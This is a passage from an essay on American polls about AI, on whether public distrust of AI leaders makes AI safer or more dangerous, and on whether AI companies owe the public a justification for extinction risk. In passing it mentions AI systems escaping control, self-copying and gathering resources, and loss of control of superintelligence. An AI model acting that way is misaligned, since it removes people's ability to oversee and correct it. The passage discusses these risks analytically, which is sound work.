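Kestin and Soares also compared opinions before and after the Harvard talk on human extinction, but that was not a deliberative poll, because the audience chose to attend. A proper test would survey a random sample before and after they heard and discussed the best arguments of both Soares and Amodei. A separate group would answer the same two questionnaires without any discussion, to show how much opinion was changing anyway. Until someone runs such a test, the polls can show that people are cautious about superintelligence but not whether they would stay cautious after hearing the case for it.

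### Findings that hold up

Findings deserve the most weight when different pollsters, including sponsors who might have preferred another answer, reached them with different questions. Low trust is one example. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found that most Americans have little trust in AI companies or their leaders, and Anthropic found the same when it asked about companies making decisions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. For the true figure to be below half, the poll would have to be off by more than 24 points, several times the usual error in a good national survey.

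The expectation of job losses is just as well supported. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all put it at 70% or more, and it ranks first among the fears in Anthropic's list. More Americans are negative than positive about AI in every recent survey that Roser compared. Pew and AP-NORC both found that nearly two-thirds think AI is developing too fast, although they asked in similar ways, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Large majorities also favour putting safety before speed, even when the question mentions slower development, as Quinnipiac's did.

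Exact figures for support of a pause or a ban are unreliable because they change with the alternatives a poll offers. People who choose a ban over no rules often prefer safety standards to a ban. Whether people trust companies more than the government depends on how the pollster counts the answers. The evidence that concern jumped in 2023 comes mainly from Pew, because Gallup only began asking a comparable question that year.

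Pew and Gallup could also agree and both be wrong, because every survey misses people who refuse to take surveys, and those people may feel differently about AI. That is a reason to distrust small differences, such as whether 50% or 55% of people are mainly concerned, but this kind of error is very unlikely to have made a trusting public look distrustful.

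## Is public distrust of AI leaders a safety problem?

So far, public distrust of AI leaders seems to have made AI only slightly more dangerous in some ways and slightly safer in others, because it has had little effect on companies' decisions about their models. "Safety" here means a low chance that AI causes serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of control.

### When people don't listen

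Suppose an AI leader announces that his company's new model could help an amateur make a deadly virus. Distrust causes harm only if people disbelieve him because of who he is, don't hear the same warning from anyone they trust, and then fail to do something that would have helped.

People are less likely to be persuaded by a source they distrust, at least at first. In 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, which argued that a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all topics, a net 23% of students moved towards an article's view when the source was trustworthy, but only 7% did when it was untrustworthy. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument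 and forgot who had made it. Distrust may therefore delay belief more than prevent it, but even a short delay matters if the danger is a week away.

The second is less likely. In Anthropic's YouGov survey, far more people trusted independent experts than AI companies to make decisions about AI, so people could be more receptive to the same warning from scientists. Events can also alarm people who dismiss AI leaders' warnings, as the story of OpenAI's escaped model did in Engagious's focus groups. Disbelief is most dangerous when only the company can see the problem, for example in a model it hasn't released.

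Distrust can also lead people to ignore instructions in an emergency. Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. About a quarter thought the outbreak wasn't real, and those who had little trust in the authorities were less willing to accept a vaccine. People may also do more than officials ask. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That was about 3,500 people, but roughly 144,000 left. The plant's owner had played down the accident, and officials had contradicted one another.

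In an AI emergency, though, most of the instructions would come from governments and employers. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in a program that hospitals use, it could switch the program off on its own servers without having to persuade patients. A developer can't do this with a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. The Ebola evidence is therefore a better reason to worry about declining trust in government than about Altman's or Amodei's ratings.

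### Badly aimed rules and relocation

Angry voters may also support rules that don't address the danger. Ojha, in *AI has a PR problem*, worries that rage at individual executives can replace serious attempts to govern AI systems. Local votes on data centres offer some support for a related concern. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists the 27 restrictive or critical measures that voters approved in November, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. None of the 27 regulated what an AI system may do, so a bookkeeper who voted for a ban because she feared for her job is as likely to lose it as before.

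But many voters had other reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports concerns about power bills, land use and local control, all of which local planning rules can address. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. This is a sensible response to the fear of paying for an abandoned building. Such measures are badly aimed only if they were meant to make AI safer.

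They could still do harm if they took time that legislators would have spent on better laws. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Nobody has shown that those bills displaced bills on AI safety.

Local bans on data centres may also push construction into places with weaker oversight. Gradient Flow, a newsletter on AI, argues that developers who can't build in one town will go to Texas, Tennessee, the Dakotas or another country, perhaps an authoritarian one. They probably look elsewhere, since a data centre can serve customers hundreds of miles away. But some places that seemed welcoming are now restricting data centres too. Texas paused new grid connections for data centres in the summer of 2026, and Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year ban after Google proposed a data centre in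 a neighbouring Minnesota town, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

Moving a data centre doesn't necessarily free its owner from AI rules. The site determines who inspects the generators and the water supply, but rules on testing a model usually depend on where the company is based or sells its products. Moving a data centre abroad is riskier because the host government could seize the computers or demand access to the models on them.

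### Secrecy and political money

A company that expects a hostile reaction has a reason to say less. Gradient Flow describes local officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements and so couldn't tell residents who was building a data centre, how big it would be or how much electricity it would use. Contractors leaked the details anyway, and many residents concluded that the council and the company had made a secret deal. But companies use these agreements routinely, so in this case secrecy seems to have caused distrust more than the other way round. Some states now restrict the agreements.

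Public hostility could plausibly lead AI companies to publish fewer safety test results, if opponents used every admission in attack advertisements. There is little direct evidence that this has happened, but hiding those results would be more dangerous than hiding the size of a building.

AI companies and their investors have spent money on politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (Lansing, 2026) reports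 that Anthropic-funded candidates had mixed results in November. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law.

Spending against regulation makes AI more dangerous if it defeats good safety laws, but it is harder to blame distrust for that danger. An industry the public trusted would also want favourable laws, and could probably get them for less money because fewer voters would object.

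### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Authorities say that less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. They say the police who arrested him found kerosene and a document about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". Nobody was hurt (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, Associated Press).

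Prosecutors say the document also listed the names and addresses of AI executives. San Francisco's district attorney charged the man with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard, and he also faces federal charges. He has pleaded not guilty. In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire also struck the house a few days after the fire.

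If the document is what prosecutors say it is, fear of extinction had more to do with the attack than ordinary distrust did. Distrust is also much too common to predict violence. Going by Quinnipiac's September poll, roughly 120 million American adults have no trust in AI leaders, and almost none have attacked anyone. The best-known campaigners condemned the violence. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, said the suspect had posted 34 messages in its online forum and that none explicitly called for violence.

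A single attack can still make AI less safe. Executives who fear for their families may stop appearing in public, companies may refuse visits from outsiders on security grounds, and politicians may start to treat peaceful critics as a threat. Altman's first response was milder. He published a photograph of his husband and child to try to deter another attacker, wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and asked people to calm their rhetoric.

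### How distrust could make AI safer

Distrust can lead to safety laws if voters want someone to check the companies, politicians see an advantage in agreeing, and the resulting law changes what companies do. Voters do want someone to check the companies. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans and 43% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be "very positive", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

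Politicians have less reason to act because few people base their votes on AI, but some have acted anyway. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Public opinion probably made the law easier to pass, but researchers and legislators had been working on such rules for years, and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

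Whether a law changes companies' behaviour depends on its design. Making companies liable for harm gives them a reason to prevent it, since a $10 million precaution is worth buying if it avoids a $50 million lawsuit. Liability works badly for the worst disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $20 trillion of damage and so has too little reason to prevent it. Compulsory testing before release avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards.

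Distrust might also lead people to keep checking AI systems instead of relying on them blindly. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When the computer missed an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

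Distrust of AI leaders probably doesn't make people more careful with AI output. Americans' use of chatbots has grown while their trust in the companies has stayed low. Someone who thinks Sam Altman is dishonest may still have ChatGPT write a contract and sign it without reading it. He needs to doubt the contract itself, and his opinion of Altman doesn't help him find the faulty clause. Too much doubt can also do harm, as when a nurse ignores a correct alarm because the machine has been wrong before.

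### Data centres as a test

Public opinion might have almost no effect on AI developers, in which case distrust would neither reduce safety nor improve it. Data centres are the best test of public influence so far, because people can oppose them through planning hearings, lawsuits and votes.

In the Annenberg survey, 49% of people opposed new data centres in their area (31% strongly), 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. Gallup found seven in ten opposed, and part of the difference may come from how easily people could give a neutral answer in each survey. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

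Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts the data centres that local opposition has blocked or delayed. The figures for 2025 come from Lichtenberg's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
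| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The second-quarter total was lower, but it still equaled more than half the number of large projects Data Center Watch began tracking in those months. The organization sells reports about political risks to data centres, so it has a reason to count generously, and it counts a project delayed by six months the same as a cancelled one. Cancellations are a stricter measure. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that local opposition ended two projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The 25 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, about 4% of what analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035.

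Companies kept building data centres despite local opposition. In May, the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six of the largest American data centre companies to $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. It thought a shortage of computer chips was a more pressing constraint than local opposition. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after a vote against it.

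Lichtenberg estimates that the blocked projects are worth 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending. Moody's forecast implies that this spending will grow about 27% in 2027. At that rate, losing 20% of spending would set the companies back about eleven months, and losing 8% would set them back about four. The delay is probably shorter, because companies have postponed some of the blocked projects rather than cancelled them, and can build others elsewhere.

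Data centre developers faced more political opposition after May. In July, New York paused environmental permits for new data centres that would use at least 50 megawatts, the first statewide pause in the country, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. In November, developers lost all but one of the local votes. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three newly elected Democratic governors had promised to re-examine data centre expansion. In *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, the investment newsletter writers Rike and Buchanan (2026) still expect a huge amount of new capacity to open in 2027, but consider later years uncertain.

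The industry responded within days. Companies rushed to offer communities a better deal (Curi, 2026, *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand*). OpenAI pledged to keep its data centres from straining local resources, and the chipmaker Nvidia turned towards refitting small existing sites (Hess, 2026, *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies*). But money may not be enough. Gradient Flow argues that when trust is low, a larger payment can look like an attempt to buy consent.

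Public opposition can therefore change where companies build and what they pay, and in a few years it may change how much they build. The concessions concern electricity, water and money, and none requires a company to test a model more thoroughly or delay its release. Opposition to data centres could still improve safety indirectly, by slowing the growth in computing power and giving researchers more time. That would help only if researchers used the time well and companies didn't respond to a shortage of computing power by devoting a smaller share of it to safety.

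### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Public distrust affected two older technologies in very different ways. American nuclear power shows how distrust can lead to better oversight. The Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics said it couldn't do both honestly, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the government tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and the power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. No American nuclear plant has had as serious an accident since.

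Distrust also helped stop new plants, although rising costs had already sharply reduced orders before the accident. Coal supplied much of the electricity that nuclear plants might have, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. The effect is clearer in Germany, which closed about half of its nuclear capacity within a few years of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution, mostly from coal, was killing about 1,100 people a year. German nuclear plants had never caused deaths on a scale close to that. Distrust made nuclear plants safer, but it made the electricity supply as a whole more dangerous where coal replaced them.

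European distrust of genetically modified (GM) crops began partly with mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that the disease had probably killed people. The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe later that year, when few people trusted what officials said about food. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and then introduced strict rules on labelling and tracing them.

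There is little sign that opposition to genetically modified (GM) food prevented any illness. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that GM foods on the market were more dangerous to eat than other foods. The German chemical company BASF moved its plant science headquarters to North Carolina in 2012 because Europeans wouldn't accept its products, while European farmers kept feeding their animals imported GM soya. Opposition also held back "golden rice", a crop designed to prevent the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills children in poor countries. A Philippine court halted its cultivation in 2024, though breeders had also struggled for years to make it yield well.

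The nuclear reforms improved safety because the hazard was real and distrust led to inspections. Opposition to GM foods mostly blocked products whose health risks turned out to be small. Support for AI testing and liability resembles the nuclear reforms, while bans on data centres resemble the refusal to grow GM crops. But unlike a crop ban, which at least keeps the crop out of local fields, a data centre ban leaves a town exposed to the effects of AI run elsewhere.

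### Trustworthiness before trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and a 2013 talk, she argued that trust is good only when people place it well. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him with billions of dollars, and more trust would have increased their losses. Sensible people also trust others for particular purposes. In O'Neill's example, you might trust a teacher to teach a class but not to drive the school minibus. Polls on whether people trust AI leaders in general therefore measure a general trust that a careful person would avoid.

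In her view, companies should first be trustworthy and then give people evidence of it that they can use. One way is for companies to make themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it offers to refund any pair of socks. The offer gives customers reason to believe the socks are good, because the shop loses money if they aren't. Publishing everything is not enough, because a 200-page safety report can be completely open and still be useless to a nurse whose hospital has bought the software.

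Schneier and Sanders, in *Trust Issues in AI*, put more weight on openness. They call the corporate AI industry closed "and thus untrustworthy", because a few companies decide in secret and for their own benefit how to train their models. They want governments and civil society to develop public models, with transparency and incentives that serve the public interest. On O'Neill's account, the inference from closed to untrustworthy is too strong. Secrecy deprives outsiders of a reason to trust a company, but the company may still be careful. Openness doesn't guarantee safety either, since an open company may publish a dangerous model. Schneier and Sanders's argument about incentives is stronger, because a company that profits from releasing a model quickly always has a reason to cut corners.

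A difficulty for O'Neill is that few people can judge evidence about AI safety for themselves. They would have to rely on inspectors and decide whether those inspectors deserve trust, which is still easier than judging the evidence. For example, a nurse who can't assess a model can find out who pays its inspector and whether that inspector has ever failed a model.

The table combines whether the public trusts AI leaders with whether they deserve it.

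| | AI leaders are trustworthy | AI leaders are untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The public trusts them** | People act on true warnings and use sound products, but may stop checking | People rely on unsafe products, and few demand tests until something goes wrong |
| **The public distrusts them** | People may ignore true warnings and go without useful products | People are on their guard, but remain in danger if nobody has the power to intervene |

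The most dangerous combination is public trust in untrustworthy leaders. Boeing came close to this with the 737 MAX. The company had an excellent reputation, and the US aviation regulator let its employees do much of the aircraft's safety certification. Boeing played down a piece of software that could push the plane's nose down, and most pilots didn't know it existed. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the plane.

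Distrust of trustworthy leaders could also be catastrophic if people ignored a crucial warning. But these leaders have a strong reason to correct the mistake, and they can invite inspectors, publish results that others can check and ask scientists to repeat the warning. Untrustworthy leaders who already have the public's trust could lose it through an inspection and have nothing to gain from one, so they will resist inspection for as long as they can.

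## Do AI companies owe the public a justification?

A surgeon with a perfect record may not operate on a sleeping stranger, because her skill doesn't give her the right to take risks with his body. Similarly, an AI company could be competent and honest and still owe something to the people it puts at risk. The argument that it owes them a justification runs as follows:

1. AI developers knowingly expose everyone to serious risks, and they are reshaping institutions that everyone has to live under.
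2. Whoever holds power of that kind must justify it to the people subject to it.
3. Selling a popular product, obeying the law and expecting good results do not supply that justification.
4. AI developers therefore owe the public a justification.

The argument doesn't show that anyone must stop building AI, because a company can owe a justification and have a good one. Premise 2 needs the most defence, because most of the relevant philosophical theories are about governments.

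### What developers know and what they control

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A year earlier, Amodei had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

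These numbers are guesses, and Axios points out that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But a driver who thinks his brakes have a one in ten chance of failing knowingly endangers others when he sets off, even if a mechanic would have said one in a hundred. Someone who thinks AI could never cause extinction might still accept premise 1, since the same companies warn that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons.

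In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) measures power over others by how deeply it can affect them, how much of their lives it reaches, and how many people it covers. He counts exposing people to risk as part of that power. By this measure, the executives who decide whether to train a model that might kill everyone have a great deal of power, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

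AI leaders may also influence which futures people think possible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that people find it hard to object when the debate already assumes that AGI is the next stage of human history and that the companies building it are its necessary stewards. That seems overstated, since most Americans want superintelligence either never or only once someone has proved it safe.

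The claim about institutions is weaker than the claim about risk. Companies often change strangers' lives through ordinary competition. Container shipping, for example, put many dockers out of work, and few people think its inventors owed every docker a justification. AI leaders differ mainly in the scale of the change they intend. They expect whole classes of jobs to disappear, and some expect the present economic system to stop making sense.

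### Why power needs justifying

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how governments must justify their power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) quotes his "liberal principle of legitimacy", by which political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse "in the light of their common human reason". Rawls thought reasonable people would always disagree about religion and how to live, yet they all have to obey the same laws. If a Catholic majority banned divorce because the Church forbids it, Protestants would have to obey for a reason they don't share. If the majority argued instead that divorce harms children, Protestants might still disagree, but they could assess that argument without accepting Catholic doctrine.

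The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that Rawls's standard doesn't require everyone to have agreed to a law, but that lawmakers can't justify a law just by being right. Under this standard, an executive who is correct that superintelligence will benefit everyone would still have to give other people reasons they could accept.

Rawls wrote about states, whose power he thought needed justifying because it is always coercive. Unlike states, AI companies can't imprison people. Rawls did treat the distribution of income and wealth as a matter of basic justice, and AI that did most paid work would transform that distribution. But he would mainly have asked the lawmakers who allowed this to justify it, so his principle supports a duty on governments more directly than on companies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, some later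 theorists count pressure from social structures as a kind of coercion. A clerk who must use AI to keep her job is under such pressure, even though no law requires it.

T. M. Scanlon's theory applies to private individuals as well as governments. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People could reasonably reject a principle that let anyone impose a 10% risk of death on others whenever they expected large benefits. But a woman dying of cancer might also reject a principle that forbade all risky research. Under Scanlon's test, developers owe a justification both to her and to the people they put at risk, but the test doesn't determine in advance whose complaint is stronger. Because it is a general test of right and wrong, it also doesn't settle who has the authority to make decisions for everyone.

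In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* (2014), the German philosopher Rainer Forst criticises the habit of thinking about justice as a mother dividing a cake. People argue about the size of the slices but forget to ask how the cake was made and who has the authority to divide it. He thinks everyone has a basic right to a justification of the social relations they live under, and to take part as an equal in deciding them. If a dictator gave people everything they needed, they might be better off, but in Forst's view their society would be no more just. Promises of abundance and a share of AI's profits likewise address what people would receive, but not who gets to decide.

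Forst doesn't limit this right to states. It applies wherever some people rule or dominate others, including by economic means, so he gives premise 2 its most direct support. In his account, power works by giving people reasons to act. *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification* (2020) disputes the steps from there to the conclusion that power requires justification. A mugger, for example, gives his victim a reason to hand over her wallet, but that alone doesn't show that he owes her a justification. To reach that conclusion, Forst needs the moral claim that people are equals whom others may not simply push around. Most people accept that claim, but it supports the duty more than his theory of how power works does.

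Bernard Williams wanted a standard that relied less on moral theory. He thought a state's first task was to provide security and the conditions for cooperation, and that it then had to justify how it did so, a requirement he called the "basic legitimation demand". He added that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power in question produced that acceptance. Williams was writing about those who claim a right to rule, which AI companies don't. His demand would apply to them more clearly if their systems came to run armies or courts.

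In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argued that many American employers rule their workers much as a dictator would, by giving orders and punishing disobedience without letting workers have a say. She rejected the defence that workers can quit, comparing it to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Her book is about employees, and OpenAI doesn't give orders to the general public. But the public can't leave a world that contains superintelligence, so the defence that people are free to leave is even weaker in their case.

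Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that companies that govern people through computers must meet some of the standards for state power if the stakes are comparably high. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. When ChatGPT refuses a request, for example, it enforces a rule that OpenAI wrote. His theory fits a chatbot used by a billion people better than it fits an unreleased model that might escape, because OpenAI doesn't govern anyone merely by training a model.

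No single theory covers everything AI companies do. Scanlon's theory best fits the risk of death, Lazar's fits the rules that companies build into their products, and Forst's fits their influence over the economy. Together, the theories make premise 2 plausible without falsely assuming that AI companies are states.

AI leaders could defend themselves with some of the same philosophy. Many liberal philosophers hold that whoever interferes with another person's freedom has to justify it. A ban on superintelligence would interfere with the freedom of people who want to build it, so legislators would have to justify the ban. But if freedom includes protection from risks of death, as Lazar thinks, then developers who expose people to such risks also interfere with their freedom and would owe a justification too.

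### Risking everyone's life

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge that is starting to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman has asked very few of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

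A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. The expected number is an average, weighted by probability, of two outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which everyone does. At the 10% that Hubinger considers a minimum, it is 800 million. Even a one in a million chance gives 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström hesitates to rely on that last figure because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses, but 1% is not a tiny chance.

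Large benefits could outweigh such a risk if only the total number of deaths mattered. About 60 million people die every year. If AI prevented ten million of those deaths a year, it would save 80 million lives in eight years. A 1% risk of extinction could then be worth taking, because 80 million is 1% of the world's roughly eight billion people.

But developers could build the same AI later and more safely. Suppose three years of extra safety work would halve the risk. During the delay, 30 million people would die waiting for the cures, but halving the risk would save 40 million in expectation. If the work took five years, 50 million would die waiting, and going ahead would be better. The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows, and the companies estimating them profit from going ahead. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might be born in the future. Including them would make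 extinction far worse, though Häggström considers this unnecessary because people alive today are already in danger.

Adding up deaths also leaves out who takes the risk and who benefits. Surgeons may not kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs. AI is less clear-cut, because the person it might kill is also someone it might cure. But the trade is better for some people than others. An 80-year-old with cancer might gladly accept a 1% risk for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old has more to lose and can more easily wait.

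The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter", in return for continued AI development. Other people would accept only a much lower risk, but they couldn't opt out of a higher one, because AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Häggström adds that the risks accumulate if developers accept the same figure for every release. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

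Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people endanger one another all the time. A commuter may run someone over, and a man with flu may pass it to a friend who dies. Decker is right that imposing a risk isn't always wrong. But about 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly one in 8,500 people, so a 1% risk of death equals the risk from about 85 years of American traffic. Drivers also benefit from other people's driving, and society allows them to impose the risk only under rules that voters can change, including requirements for a licence and insurance.

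Medical researchers face much stricter rules than AI companies do. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, makes each participant's voluntary consent essential, so a researcher may not secretly test a drug on anyone, even if she expects it to save many lives. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires an independent committee to approve each study, lets participants withdraw, and puts their rights ahead of the search for knowledge.

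If these rules were applied literally to superintelligence, any one of eight billion people could veto it. Häggström doesn't go that far, and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that giving everyone a veto would stop almost every large engineering project, while anything less isn't informed consent because people can't opt out.

Since 1996, American regulators have allowed some emergency medical trials without consent when patients can't give it, such as when their hearts have stopped. Researchers must have reason to think the treatment could help those patients, consult the local community and publish their plans beforehand. Because they can't ask the patient, they have to justify the trial to more people. Häggström similarly wants AI companies to have "democratically legitimate collective consent", won in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The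 2026 midterms fell far short of that, since hardly any voters said AI had decided their vote.

### Customers, laws and good results

Customers can accept a risk only for themselves, so an AI company can't show that it has public approval by pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who choose to use its products. Someone who pays for ChatGPT has not agreed to anything on behalf of a neighbour, who would also die if a later model killed everyone. Paying for ChatGPT doesn't mean the customer has personally agreed to superintelligence either.

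Obeying the law isn't enough if the law doesn't address the danger. Companies legally sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors began warning about it in the 1920s. The law also requires little of companies that promise to serve the public. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* criticises the Delaware law on companies with a stated public benefit, such as Anthropic. These companies must report on that benefit every two years, but they don't have to publish the report or meet any measurable standard. Shareholders can in theory sue if the board neglects the mission, but other members of the public can't.

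Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify power, because they address only what it is for, and people can also ask how its holders use it and who has the right to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps that could trace an infected person's contacts. The apps worked well only with software from Apple and Google, which designed it to protect privacy and so prevented it from helping human contact tracers. The companies may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that they made a choice for everyone that belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

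A. John Simmons similarly distinguishes showing that states are a good thing from showing that a particular state has a right to rule. A town may need a fire brigade, but that doesn't entitle one resident to appoint himself fire chief and charge his neighbours for the service. Even if the world would be better off with superintelligence, it wouldn't follow that OpenAI may build it.

Some philosophers give results more weight. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than using their own judgment would. For example, a sailor should follow the instructions of a pilot who knows the harbour. On this view, a company that judged AI risks better than anyone else might be entitled to make some decisions about them. But the company would still have to explain itself, because people would need evidence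 that its judgment was better.

Lazar considers a similar case from medicine, where most patients would choose a drug that works over one that doctors can explain. He replies that patients have good grounds for this choice, because trials have tested the drug, and their doctors are trustworthy and want them to recover. But nobody can run a trial of superintelligence without exposing the whole world to it, and a company may profit from releasing a model that its users would be safer without.

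### Objections and replies

Inventors have rarely asked permission, but societies have often demanded more from those whose work endangered outsiders. Gutenberg didn't consult the scribes whose work he replaced, and most people are glad he didn't, but a printing press couldn't kill everyone. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard until a panel of residents had examined the risks. The panel let the work continue with extra precautions. A company can also justify its invention to people without giving each of them a veto.

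The closest precedent for risking everything is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but still wrote in their report that further work on the question was "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's statement in its GPT-4 technical report that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but that the risks needed further research. In both cases, people went ahead without asking those who would have died if they had been wrong, though the physicists had the excuse of wartime secrecy.

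A better objection is that elected legislatures, not companies, speak for the public. If OpenAI held its own referendum on the future of work, it would be taking over politicians' job. This is a good reason to leave the final decision to legislatures, but it doesn't excuse companies from explaining themselves. American law doesn't forbid building superintelligence, but that doesn't mean legislators have approved it. Legislators also depend on companies for much of what they know about unreleased models.

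*AI needs guardrails not industry self rule* warns that the companies rewarded for selling AI are also helping to define how much risk is acceptable. Lazar describes how letting companies shape the rules can go wrong in copyright law. Governments left much of its enforcement to online platforms, which mainly want to avoid being sued and so delete material that legislators had not decided to ban.

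Others object that the public knows too little about AI to judge a company's reasons. Most theories of public justification allow for this by asking what people would accept if they had better information and reasoned well, which philosophers call *idealization*. If a man opposes a vaccine because he thinks it contains a microchip, his objection doesn't make the vaccine unjustified. But idealization doesn't automatically favour the companies, because people who learned more about AI might become more worried, as some of Anthropic's own researchers are.

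Idealization can also be abused, because a company could imagine a public so rational that it agreed with the company about everything. Some philosophers therefore prefer a moderate version, in which the idealized person is better informed but still enough like the real person that the real person would have reason to listen to her. Doctors have to explain a treatment in words patients can understand because patients know little about pharmacology. Lazar likewise thinks companies owe an explanation that any reasonably competent citizen could follow, even if few people read it.

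AI leaders most often justify continuing by saying that if they stopped, someone worse would take the lead. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* points out that a company's decision depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a careful company would create a 10% risk of extinction by winning the race, and its rivals would create a 15% risk if it dropped out. By staying in, it would save 400 million lives in expectation. If that were true, the company would have a strong reason to continue.

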